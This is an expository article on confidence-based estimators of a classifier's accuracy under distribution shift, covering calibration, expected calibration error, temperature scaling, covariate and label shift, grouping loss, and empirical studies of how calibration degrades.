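# Confidence-based estimators of accuracy under distribution shift

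## The task: predicting accuracy where there are no labels

Confidence-based estimators of accuracy predict how often a classifier will be right on unlabelled data. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and most modern classifiers also give a probability for every class. The estimators work from those probabilities. They are useful under distribution shift, when the new data differ from the data used to train and test the model, because the accuracy measured in testing may no longer hold.

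In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems, using 158,323 images in all. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on patients from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients. Neither did significantly worse on images from Indiana, but those estimates were rough because the images included only 39 pneumonia cases. Pneumonia was also much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those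 from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

A model's performance can drop even within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. Collection of the second set ran almost a year longer.

Now take a hospital that wants to use an X-ray classifier developed elsewhere, the example with which Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, motivate the problem. In the standard setting, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, spell out, the hospital has the following to work with:

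- the model, which stays fixed;
- labelled data from the source (the distribution that the training data came from) that the model did not see in training, usually called validation data;
- unlabelled data from the target, here the hospital's own X-rays.

The aim is to estimate the model's accuracy on the target data, not to improve the model. Labelling a sample of target images would provide a direct estimate, but radiologists' time is expensive, and the sample soon goes out of date if the mix of patients keeps changing.

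### Confidence and calibration

For each input, a network with K classes computes K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the prediction matches the true label. Computing confidence doesn't require labels, so confidence-based estimators use it to predict accuracy. How well this works depends on how closely confidence follows accuracy.

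A classifier is fully calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p is correct, for every p. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the intuition: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. (A weaker property, calibration-in-the-large, asks only that mean confidence equal accuracy over a whole dataset.)

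The usual way to check calibration is with a reliability diagram, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal; points below it mean that the model is overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the diagram's advantage over a single number as its coverage of the whole range of confidence. However, the diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, and a large gap matters little if the bin is nearly empty.

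The expected calibration error (ECE) takes bin size into account. If bin m holds nₘ of the n predictions, then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 have confidence 0.6 and 24 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

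Modern networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while a much older and smaller design had 4.9%. Their explanation, which they don't claim is causal, is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising confidence.

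Temperature scaling is a simple repair, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls it arguably the most common one. It divides all logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63, but the first class is still the most probable. The most probable class stays the same for every input, so temperature scaling changes neither the predictions nor the accuracy.

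One chooses T by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled validation data. This is the sum, over examples, of −log of the probability the model gives to the true label. The fitted T is usually above 1, since most networks need their confidence lowered. Fitting this one parameter cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

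Those figures come from test data drawn from the same distribution as the validation data, which Guo and colleagues state as an assumption. Without target labels, one can fit T only on the source, with no guarantee that it will suit the target. Zech and colleagues did not report applying any such correction to their pneumonia models, which were poorly calibrated when tested at a different site. The slopes of their calibration plots, which would be 1 if predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies, ranged from 0.047 (trained at Mount Sinai, tested at the NIH) to 10.4 (trained at the NIH, tested at Mount Sinai). Slopes this far from 1 are roughly what one would expect when a model moves between a site where a third of the images show the disease and a site where one in eighty does.

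### Kinds of shift

How a shift affects calibration depends on what has changed. P denotes the source distribution, Q the target distribution, X the input and Y its label. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) formally defines the two most studied kinds of shift, covariate shift and label shift.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency, P(X) ≠ Q(X), while the probability of each label given the input stays the same, P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). For example, a car park's number-plate reader might be trained mostly on daytime photographs and then used mostly at night. Dark pictures become more common, but any particular picture still shows the same plate. The source data are useful here only if the target inputs could also have occurred in the source.

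Under label shift, the class proportions change, P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). For example, flu is more common in January than in June, but its symptoms are the same. A patient with a given cough is therefore more likely to have flu in January. Label shift changes the probability of a label given the input, but only through the change in class proportions.

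Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, if a reader who used to keep a shop's newsletter starts marking it as spam, the correct label changes even though the text is the same.

Unlabelled data are not always enough to distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray looks cloudy. At the source hospital, half the patients have pneumonia, and 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy have cloudy images, so the model is right 80% of the time. At the target hospital, 36% of the images are cloudy. If this is covariate shift, a cloudy image still means pneumonia with probability 0.75 and a clear one still means health with probability 0.875, so accuracy is 83%. But label shift that reduced pneumonia from 50% to 10% of patients would also make 36% of images cloudy, and accuracy would then be 72%. The model's outputs are identical in both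 cases, so any estimator that uses only those outputs must return the same figure for both and be wrong about at least one.

Garg and colleagues prove that, even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs, one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible Q(Y|X). To see why in the two-class case, suppose that two candidates for Q(Y|X) remain and disagree on some inputs. A classifier that answers 0 wherever the first candidate gives class 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 1 wherever it gives class 1 a lower one, makes more errors under the first candidate than under the second, yet the unlabelled data are the same. So no method works for every shift, and every estimator relies on an assumption, stated or not. Someone who knows that the shift is covariate shift, or label shift,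 can reweight the labelled source examples by the ratio of target to source probability (the importance weight) and compute the accuracy. Confidence-based estimators assume instead that some relation between the model's outputs and its errors, observed on the source, still holds on the target.

### Judging an estimator

The proof allows for any classifier and any shift, so it does not show how well such an assumption works on the shifts that occur in practice. Researchers test this by taking labeled target sets, withholding the labels from the estimator and comparing its estimates with the true accuracy. They usually report the mean absolute estimation error (MAE), the average over target sets of the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. If an estimator gives 70% and 60% for two target sets where the true accuracy is 65% and 62%, its MAE is 3.5 points.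 The MAE ignores the direction of the error, although a hospital would presumably much rather have an estimate that is too low than one that is too high.

A useful baseline is the error from assuming that source accuracy carries over to the shifted data. Guillory and colleagues found that this assumption was off by an average of 23 percentage points across twelve ImageNet models on natural shifts, which arise from how people collected the images, and by 33 points on synthetic shifts, which a program creates by altering images.

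The same test sets appear throughout this literature. Most are variants of ImageNet or of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

- ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C contain the ordinary test images after artificial damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five severities, plus four extra types.
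- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set of 10,000 images, for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions of objects from 200 of the 1,000 classes.
- BREEDS groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and can put different subpopulations in the training and target data, as if a model learned "dog" from some breeds and then met only others.
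- WILDS collects shifts from real applications, among them satellite images from later years and other regions, microscope images from new experimental batches, product reviews by new reviewers, and online comments that mention particular demographic groups.

Accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which looks like the mildest of these, was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set. Sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point either way, so it cannot explain the drop. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images, which suggests that small decisions in cleaning a dataset can cause a considerable shift.

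The choice of target sets also affects the MAE. Garg and colleagues use 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet (19 types at five severities) but only four natural variants of the full dataset (three versions of ImageNet-V2, plus ImageNet-Sketch). A single average would mostly reflect errors on corrupted copies of the same photographs, so they report natural and synthetic shifts separately. This matters because a method that copes with synthetic shifts may still fail on natural ones, as Guillory and colleagues warn.

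The table below lists the main estimators. "Outputs" are softmax probabilities, often with temperature scaling applied. Fitting the temperature requires labelled source data, whichever estimator is used. A "score" is a single number, such as confidence, computed from the outputs for one input to rank how likely the prediction is to be right.

| Estimator | What it computes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
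| Average confidence (AC) | Mean confidence on the target, read as accuracy | Target outputs |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | Source accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence from source to target | Labelled source data; source and target outputs |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | Share of target inputs whose score passes a threshold that reproduces source accuracy | Labelled source data to set the threshold; source and target outputs |
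| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | Error, from the average cost of matching target softmax vectors to an expected set of labels | Target outputs; source class proportions |
| Thresholded version of COT (COTT) | Error, from the share of matching costs above a threshold | The same as COT, plus labelled source data and source outputs to set the threshold |
| Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) | Expected counts of each predicted class against each true class, and metrics derived from them | Target outputs that are calibrated on the target |

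## When mean confidence equals accuracy

Average confidence (AC) reads the mean confidence on the target as accuracy. A short calculation gives the exact condition under which it is right.

Take a random target input. Let S be the classifier's confidence, and let C be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy on the target is the expected value of C under the target distribution Q, and the expected value of AC is the expected value of S. The bias of AC is the difference between them:

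bias = E_Q[S] − E_Q[C] = E_Q[S − C]

For any model and any shift, the bias of AC is the mean difference between confidence and correctness on the target. AC is therefore unbiased if and only if mean confidence equals accuracy on the target, a condition called calibration-in-the-large.

Grouping the predictions by confidence shows how this differs from full calibration. Write a_Q(s) for the accuracy of target predictions made with confidence s. Then

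bias = E_Q[S − a_Q(S)]

The ECE averages the absolute values of the same gaps. The size of the bias is therefore at most the ECE on the target, and the two are equal when no gaps have opposite signs. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, the model is overconfident in one bin and calibrated in the other. Its mean confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.72, so the bias and the ECE are both 0.06.

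Full calibration makes every gap zero, so it guarantees that AC is unbiased. Guillory and colleagues use this fact to motivate AC. However, AC can be unbiased without full calibration. For example, a model that is overconfident by 10 points on half the target inputs and underconfident by 10 points on the other half has an ECE of 0.1, but its AC is still unbiased because the errors cancel.

With a few target labels, one can also use the identity to correct AC by subtracting the mean gap between confidence and accuracy on the labelled inputs. Suppose AC is 0.79 on 10,000 unlabelled images, and 100 labelled images from the same target have a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.65. The corrected estimate is 0.79 − 0.15 = 0.64. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) similarly combines confidence on unlabelled data with a small labelled set, and its estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly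 calibrated. Without target labels, one can measure the gap only on the source.

### When errors cancel on the source

AC can be wrong on the target even when mean confidence equals accuracy on the source. For example, a classifier's inputs might fall into two groups, with its confidence too high in one and too low in the other.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
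| Group A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 50% | 20% |
| Group B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 50% | 80% |

On the source, mean confidence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. On the target, mean confidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, but accuracy is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.72. AC is 6 points too low on the target, although the classifier's accuracy on each group is unchanged.

If group A makes up a share w of the target, the bias is 0.1w − 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1(2w − 1). The bias is zero only when w = 0.5, as in the source. The estimate is too high when group A's share is larger than that and too low when it is smaller.

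Recalibration on the source would solve this particular problem. If the classifier gave confidence 0.8 to group A and 0.7 to group B, it would be fully calibrated, and AC would equal accuracy for any mix of the two groups.

### When full calibration on the source is not enough

Suppose an X-ray classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of the source images, so it is fully calibrated on the source. Half of those images come from fixed machines, where it is right 95% of the time, and half from portable machines, where it is right 65% of the time. If the target hospital has only portable machines, AC is still 0.8, but accuracy is 0.65.

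This can happen under pure covariate shift, since portable images have become more common but the relation between an image and its diagnosis hasn't changed. Recalibration doesn't help, because a calibration map takes the confidence as its input and so gives the same output for every prediction with confidence 0.8, whichever machine took the picture.

One can separate the two problems by adding and subtracting a_P(S), the accuracy on the source at the same confidence:

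bias = E_Q[S − a_P(S)] + E_Q[a_P(S) − a_Q(S)]

The term E_Q[S − a_P(S)] is the miscalibration on the source, reweighted by how often each confidence level occurs on the target. It can be estimated from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and it accounts for the whole bias of −0.06 in the example of groups A and B. The term E_Q[a_P(S) − a_Q(S)] is the accuracy lost at a fixed level of confidence, and it accounts for the whole bias of 0.15 in the X-ray example. Estimating it requires target labels or an assumption that replaces them. Full calibration on the source is sufficient for mean confidence to equal accuracy on the target if accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. This condition is an assumption about the shift and can't be checked on the source.

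Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, prove a general result behind the X-ray example. They study safety classifiers, which label a language model's traffic as safe or unsafe, in the case where a single calibration map is used for two groups of inputs. At any score, the best single map returns the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by their shares. Its error on one group is the other group's share times the gap between the accuracies. For the portable X-rays this is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.15. The error is larger for the smaller group. If portable machines took only 1% of the source images, the error on them would be 99% of the gap.

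If we know each input's group, we can fit a separate map for each group. Sandoval and Topcu fit one map for inputs the classifier labels safe and another for those it labels unsafe. This does not help with groups that nobody has recorded.

### Calibration for every input, and grouping loss

A stronger condition does carry over. Suppose that for every input x, confidence equals r(x), the probability that the prediction is correct given x. The classifier then gives 0.95 to images from fixed machines and 0.65 to those from portable ones. Covariate shift changes neither the label probabilities nor the prediction for a given input, so r(x) is the same on the target. Accuracy on the target is the mean of r(x) over its inputs, whatever their mix, so AC is unbiased.

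This guarantee requires confidence to equal r(x) on all inputs that occur on the target, including kinds that were rare or absent on the source, for which the model had little or no training data. If the probability of a label given the input changes, as under label shift and concept shift, r(x) changes too, so confidence that was correct on the source may be wrong on the target. In the earlier example of cloudy X-rays, a classifier that gave the correct source probabilities would have an AC of 83% at the target hospital, which equals its accuracy under covariate shift but is 11 points too high under label shift.

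Grouping loss measures how far a classifier is from this condition after one has set aside its calibration errors. Suppose one scores confidence by its squared distance from correctness, (S − C)², and writes a(S) for the accuracy at confidence S. The expected score then splits into three parts:

E[(S − C)²] = E[(S − a(S))²] + E[(a(S) − r(X))²] + E[r(X)(1 − r(X))]

These are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The calibration loss is zero if the model is fully calibrated. The grouping loss is the variance of r(X) among inputs that share a confidence level. The irreducible loss remains even when confidence equals r(x), because some inputs don't determine their label. For the X-ray classifier on the source, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the irreducible loss is 0.1375, which add up to 0.16.

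*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates grouping loss with a calibrated model that assigns everyone in a group a 0.6 risk of cancer. In that group, 60% have cancer, but it could consist of one subgroup in which everyone does and another in which 20% do. The paper also constructs a two-class example in which the classifier is calibrated and as accurate as any classifier could be, yet its probability is wrong for every input. So neither high accuracy nor good calibration rules out grouping loss.

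The grouping loss is hard to measure because the data usually contain one label per input rather than the probability r(x). Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take the inputs in a narrow band of confidence, divide them into regions according to the network's internal features, and compare accuracy between regions. If predictions with confidence 0.7 split into two equally sized regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that level is at least 0.1² = 0.01, and variation within the regions could make it larger. They use one part of the labelled data to choose the regions and another to measure accuracy in them. They also correct for two effects that inflate the estimate, chance differences between small regions and differences in accuracy that arise only because confidence varies within the band.

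They applied this method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. Results were similar on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another after they recalibrated it with labels from ImageNet-R. When they looked at the images, the regions seemed to correspond to how realistic the images were or to the kind of rendition.

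Their experiment on text gave the same result. They trained a language model to judge whether a question was about a given topic, using five of the ten topics in a set of questions from Yahoo Answers. They found evidence of grouping loss on the other five topics, but not on the five used in training.

These results show that accuracy at a given confidence can vary greatly between kinds of shifted input. AC may still be unbiased on ImageNet-R as a whole, because over- and underconfidence in different regions can cancel. They may no longer cancel if the mix of inputs changes, for instance from all renditions to tattoos alone.

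The low grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet images is also little reassurance. Grouping loss is an average over the data used to measure it, so a rare subgroup barely affects it. Suppose again that portable machines took 1% of the source X-rays, with accuracy 0.65 on those and just over 0.80 on the rest. The grouping loss on the source would be about 0.0002, a hundredth of its value in the half-and-half case, but AC would still be 15 points too high at a hospital with only portable machines.

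### The hierarchy of calibration notions

The conditions so far concern only the predicted class, but others concern the whole vector of class probabilities. The list below goes from the weakest condition to the strongest. Perez-Lebel and colleagues set out three of them (full, classwise and joint calibration).

| Notion | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Calibration-in-the-large | Mean confidence equals accuracy |
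| Full calibration, also known as top-label calibration | Among predictions with confidence p, a fraction p is correct |
| Classwise calibration | For each class, among inputs to which the model gives probability p for that class, a fraction p belongs to it |
| Joint calibration | Among inputs with the same vector of probabilities, the class proportions equal that vector |
| Calibration for every input | The vector equals the true class probabilities given the input |

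Calibration for every input implies joint calibration, which implies both classwise and full calibration. Full calibration implies calibration-in-the-large. (Classwise calibration guarantees full calibration only for confidences above one half, where the class in question must be the predicted one.)

Stronger notions of calibration take more data to check. Checking joint calibration would require many inputs with nearly the same probability vector, which is infeasible with 1,000 classes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues had about 50 images per class, too few to check even classwise calibration, so they tested top-label calibration, which ignores whether the smaller probabilities are right. This doesn't matter for AC, which uses only the largest probability, but it could matter for an estimator that uses the whole vector, such as COT.

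Predictions have "calibration-in-the-large" when the mean predicted risk equals the observed event rate. The term comes from clinical prediction, where a model estimates a patient's risk of some event. Cox (1958) proposed checking predicted probabilities by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions. Well-calibrated predictions give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. With the slope fixed at 1, the fitted intercept is 0 exactly when the predictions have calibration-in-the-large.

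Van Calster and colleagues (2016) later sorted the clinical notions of calibration into four levels. Mean calibration is calibration-in-the-large. Weak calibration requires Cox's intercept of 0 and slope of 1. Moderate calibration requires the observed rate to match the prediction at every level of predicted risk, and strong calibration requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics. They considered strong calibration utopian and recommended aiming for moderate calibration. Mean calibration alone is a low standard in the clinic because a doctor acts on one patient's risk. It is enough for AC, but it must hold on the target, where a clinical team would ordinarily collect outcomes and check.

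### Theorems and simulations

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that AC is unbiased if the model is fully calibrated on the target. Under this assumption, a prediction with confidence S is correct with probability S. They average over all confidence levels, weighting each by how often it occurs on the target. Sandoval and Topcu prove the same result separately for each predicted class, and they stress that it holds only while the scores stay calibrated to current data.

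Kivimäki and colleagues also prove that AC is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true accuracy as the number n of target inputs grows. The confidence S lies between 0 and 1, so S² ≤ S. If S has mean μ, its variance is therefore at most μ − μ², which is at most 1/4. The mean of n independent confidences then has variance at most 1/(4n), so its standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points for n = 100 and 0.5 percentage points for n = 10,000.

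This bound on the variance doesn't depend on calibration. As n grows, AC always converges to the mean confidence on the target, but that mean is guaranteed to equal accuracy only if the calibration assumption holds. For the hospital with portable machines, AC would still be 0.8 with a million X-rays.

If the assumption holds, AC is a less noisy estimate of accuracy on the target distribution than the share of correct predictions among the same n inputs, even though it needs no labels for them. This is because the variance of C is the variance of S plus the mean of S(1 − S), the randomness that remains in whether a prediction is correct once its confidence is known. If every prediction has confidence 0.8, for example, AC doesn't vary at all, while the accuracy measured on 500 labelled inputs has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

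Someone monitoring a model may instead want to know its accuracy on the batch of inputs that has just arrived. This accuracy varies around AC because each prediction is like a coin toss, with heads meaning it is correct. The number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of heads among coins with different biases. Kivimäki and colleagues use it to compute confidence intervals. For 500 predictions, each with confidence 0.9, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 2.6 points either side of 90%.

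The first test of these results used artificial data that were calibrated by construction. Confidences were drawn from a mixture of high, middling and low values, and each prediction was made correct with probability equal to its confidence. The simulated shift reduced the share of high confidences until accuracy had fallen from 89.7% to 83.8%. In batches of 100 and 500, with 1,000 trials at each degree of shift, AC matched the true accuracy on average, while ATC increasingly underestimated it as the shift grew. The 95% intervals contained the true batch accuracy roughly 95% of the time. The simulation confirms the algebra and shows how noisy small batches are, but because it assumes calibration, it can't test whether real classifiers are calibrated.

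Kivimäki and colleagues' other simulation is more informative because it uses trained classifiers. The data have two features and two classes, and the probability of each class depends only on a point's position. Some clusters of points lie where the class is easy to predict and others where it is hard. They trained seven types of classifier on 100,000 points, of which 20% were hard. They then recalibrated the classifiers on another 25,000 points with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from confidence to accuracy. Next, they raised the share of hard points to 60%, which is pure covariate shift. For each degree of shift, they drew 1,000 batches of 500 points and compared AC with the batch's true accuracy.

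AC did well in a version of the task where the best possible boundary between the classes is a straight line. After recalibration, its MAE averaged 1.3 points over all models and shifts. The MAE was 1.0 even with no shift, so most of the error probably comes from chance variation in small batches.

In the other version, the best boundary is two concentric circles. The table below gives results for four of the classifiers. Calibration error here is a version of the ECE with the same number of predictions in every bin.

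| Classifier | Hard points | Accuracy | Calibration error | MAE of AC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, not recalibrated | 20% | 80.1% | 21.4% | 2.1 |
| | 60% | 51.8% | 36.6% | 27.2 |
| Logistic regression, recalibrated | 20% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| | 60% | 51.8% | 27.2% | 26.8 |
| Random forest, recalibrated | 20% | 90.6% | 1.1% | 0.9 |
| | 60% | 84.4% | 4.1% | 1.5 |
| XGBoost, recalibrated | 20% | 92.0% | 0.4% | 0.9 |
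| | 60% | 87.0% | 0.8% | 1.0 |

Naive Bayes and logistic regression are too simple to learn the circles, and their failures match the two worked examples. Without recalibration, naive Bayes's confidence on the source differed from its accuracy by more than 20 points at a typical confidence level. These errors nearly cancelled on the source, so AC was within 2.1 points of the true accuracy, but they no longer cancelled after the shift.

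After recalibration, logistic regression had almost no calibration error on the source, but AC was still off by 26.8 points after the shift. The classifier's accuracy was 80.1% on the source and 51.8% after the shift. These are also the shares of points in class 0, so it must have predicted class 0 for practically every point. Predicting class 0 with a confidence of about 0.8 every time is perfectly calibrated on the source, but it gives easy and hard points the same confidence, as the X-ray classifier did with fixed and portable machines.

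Random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, can learn the circles. Their confidence was presumably close to the probability of being correct given the input, which is the condition that still holds under covariate shift.

Across models and shifts, Kivimäki and colleagues found correlations of 0.98 (straight boundary) and 0.99 (circles) between the calibration error of the recalibrated models and the MAE of AC. The bias identity gives reason to expect a strong relation, since calibration error on the target limits the size of the bias. They conclude that AC turns accuracy estimation into a calibration problem, and Moreo proves the two problems equivalent. But these correlations use calibration error on the shifted data, which can't be computed without target labels. On the source, recalibrated logistic regression had a lower calibration error than XGBoost.

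Two features and 100,000 training points also make it unusually easy to learn the probability of each class at each position. Kivimäki and colleagues acknowledge that XGBoost may be well calibrated here only because the data are so simple, and that methods of its kind can be poorly calibrated when there are many features. They advise against relying on AC where concept shift is likely, and recommend also monitoring the inputs in case the target contains kinds of input that the source did not.

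## How calibration changes as the shift grows

AC is unbiased only if mean confidence equals accuracy on the target, which nobody can check without target labels. To find out how far calibration survives, researchers take labelled datasets from many shifts and measure it on each. People often sum up the results by saying that calibration degrades under shift, but this can mean several things:

- Calibration error rises on average as the shift grows.
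- Calibration error varies more between shifts of equal severity as that severity increases.
- The error is mostly overconfidence.

If every shift of a given severity made a model overconfident by 10 points, subtracting 10 points from AC would correct the accuracy estimate. If the overconfidence ranged from 0 to 30 points, no single correction would work for every shift. And if the model was underconfident, subtracting anything would make the estimate worse.

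### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

*Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2018), an early study, tested image classifiers on kinds of input that were missing from their training data but had the same labels. For example, one classifier was trained to tell men from women using only faces of people aged 18 to 59, then tested on younger and older people. The table gives the results for this task and two similar ones, all with an 18-layer network.

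| Task | Inputs | Error rate | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | Familiar ages | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| | Unfamiliar ages | 14.7% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| Cats or dogs | Familiar breeds | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| | Unfamiliar breeds | 9.5% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Mammals, birds, fishes, or reptiles and amphibians | Familiar species | 10.4% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| | Unfamiliar species | 29.1% | 18.7% | 11.8% |

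Many of the mistakes were made with high confidence. When the first classifier was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong on unfamiliar ages as on familiar ones. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error on familiar inputs but only 20% to 37% of it on unfamiliar ones. A higher temperature would have worked better on the unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the familiar validation images indicated this.

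Li and Hoiem suggest that training adjusts a network's probabilities only where there are training inputs. Elsewhere the probabilities are unconstrained, so they can be high without justification.

Calibration hardly changed in the study's fourth task, recognising 20 kinds of object. The ECE rose from 0.5% on familiar photographs to 1.0% on unfamiliar ones. The two sets came from collections that different researchers had drawn from the same website by similar methods. So even in this early study, changing the dataset did not always spoil calibration.

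### Increasing levels of corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used artificial corruption, which has a natural scale of severity, unlike unfamiliar breeds and ages. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, and tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set (16 types of corruption at five intensities). On both datasets, accuracy fell and calibration got worse as the intensity rose.

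They also compared several ways of getting better probabilities, including temperature scaling fitted on undamaged validation images and a deep ensemble. Their ensemble consisted of ten networks that differed only in their random starting values and the randomness of training. The ensemble's probability for a class is the average over its members. If two members both give cat a probability of 0.95, the average is also 0.95. If one gives 0.95 to cat and 0.05 to dog, and the other does the reverse, each class averages 0.5. Members tend to disagree on inputs unlike the training data, so an ensemble's confidence falls on those inputs without anyone having to detect the shift.

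Dropout is similar to an ensemble but takes less compute. It averages many predictions from one network, with a different random part of the network switched off for each prediction. The table below shows the ECE over the 80 damaged versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of the versions exceed.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
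|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling was better than no recalibration on these images and worked well at low shift intensities, but its ECE rose considerably at high ones. The ensemble held up best. On CIFAR-10, dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than the ensemble but a much higher upper quartile, so a method can be well calibrated on a typical shift and still be poorly calibrated on the worst ones.

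These figures also limit how wrong AC can be, because the size of its bias is at most the ECE on every target set. On three quarters of the damaged ImageNet sets, AC would therefore be off by at most 12.9 points with temperature scaling and 5.3 points with the ensemble.

Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium and strong corruption, so a larger network does not explain the ensemble's advantage. Five ensemble members gave most of the gain. Li and Hoiem also got their best results by combining an ensemble of ten with temperature scaling, which reduced the ECE on unfamiliar inputs to 7.7%, 4.2% and 8.0% in the three tasks above. These errors are still several times that of a single temperature-scaled network on familiar inputs.

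The methods ranked differently when Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to predict clicks on advertisements. They used 37 million examples and simulated a shift by replacing values of the categorical features at random. The median ECE was 9.7% for the single network, 11.3% after temperature scaling on source data and 10.0% for the ensemble, although the ensemble's probabilities had the lowest squared error.

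### Newer image models

The image classifiers described so far were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al.) tested whether the same trends hold for later designs, including the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other, and MLP-Mixer, which combines patches with simpler layers. These two non-convolutional designs were among the best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images, and their calibration worsened more slowly as the shift grew.

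Minderer and colleagues found that, within a family of models, larger ones were slightly worse calibrated on the source data but better calibrated under shift. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences between families, so they concluded that architecture plays a major part.

These results are evidence against the claim that strong shifts ruin the calibration of every accurate network. Calibration error still grew under shift for most models, but one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, had a lower ECE under shift than on the source. It was underconfident on the source, and the shift moved it towards overconfidence, which partly cancelled the original error.

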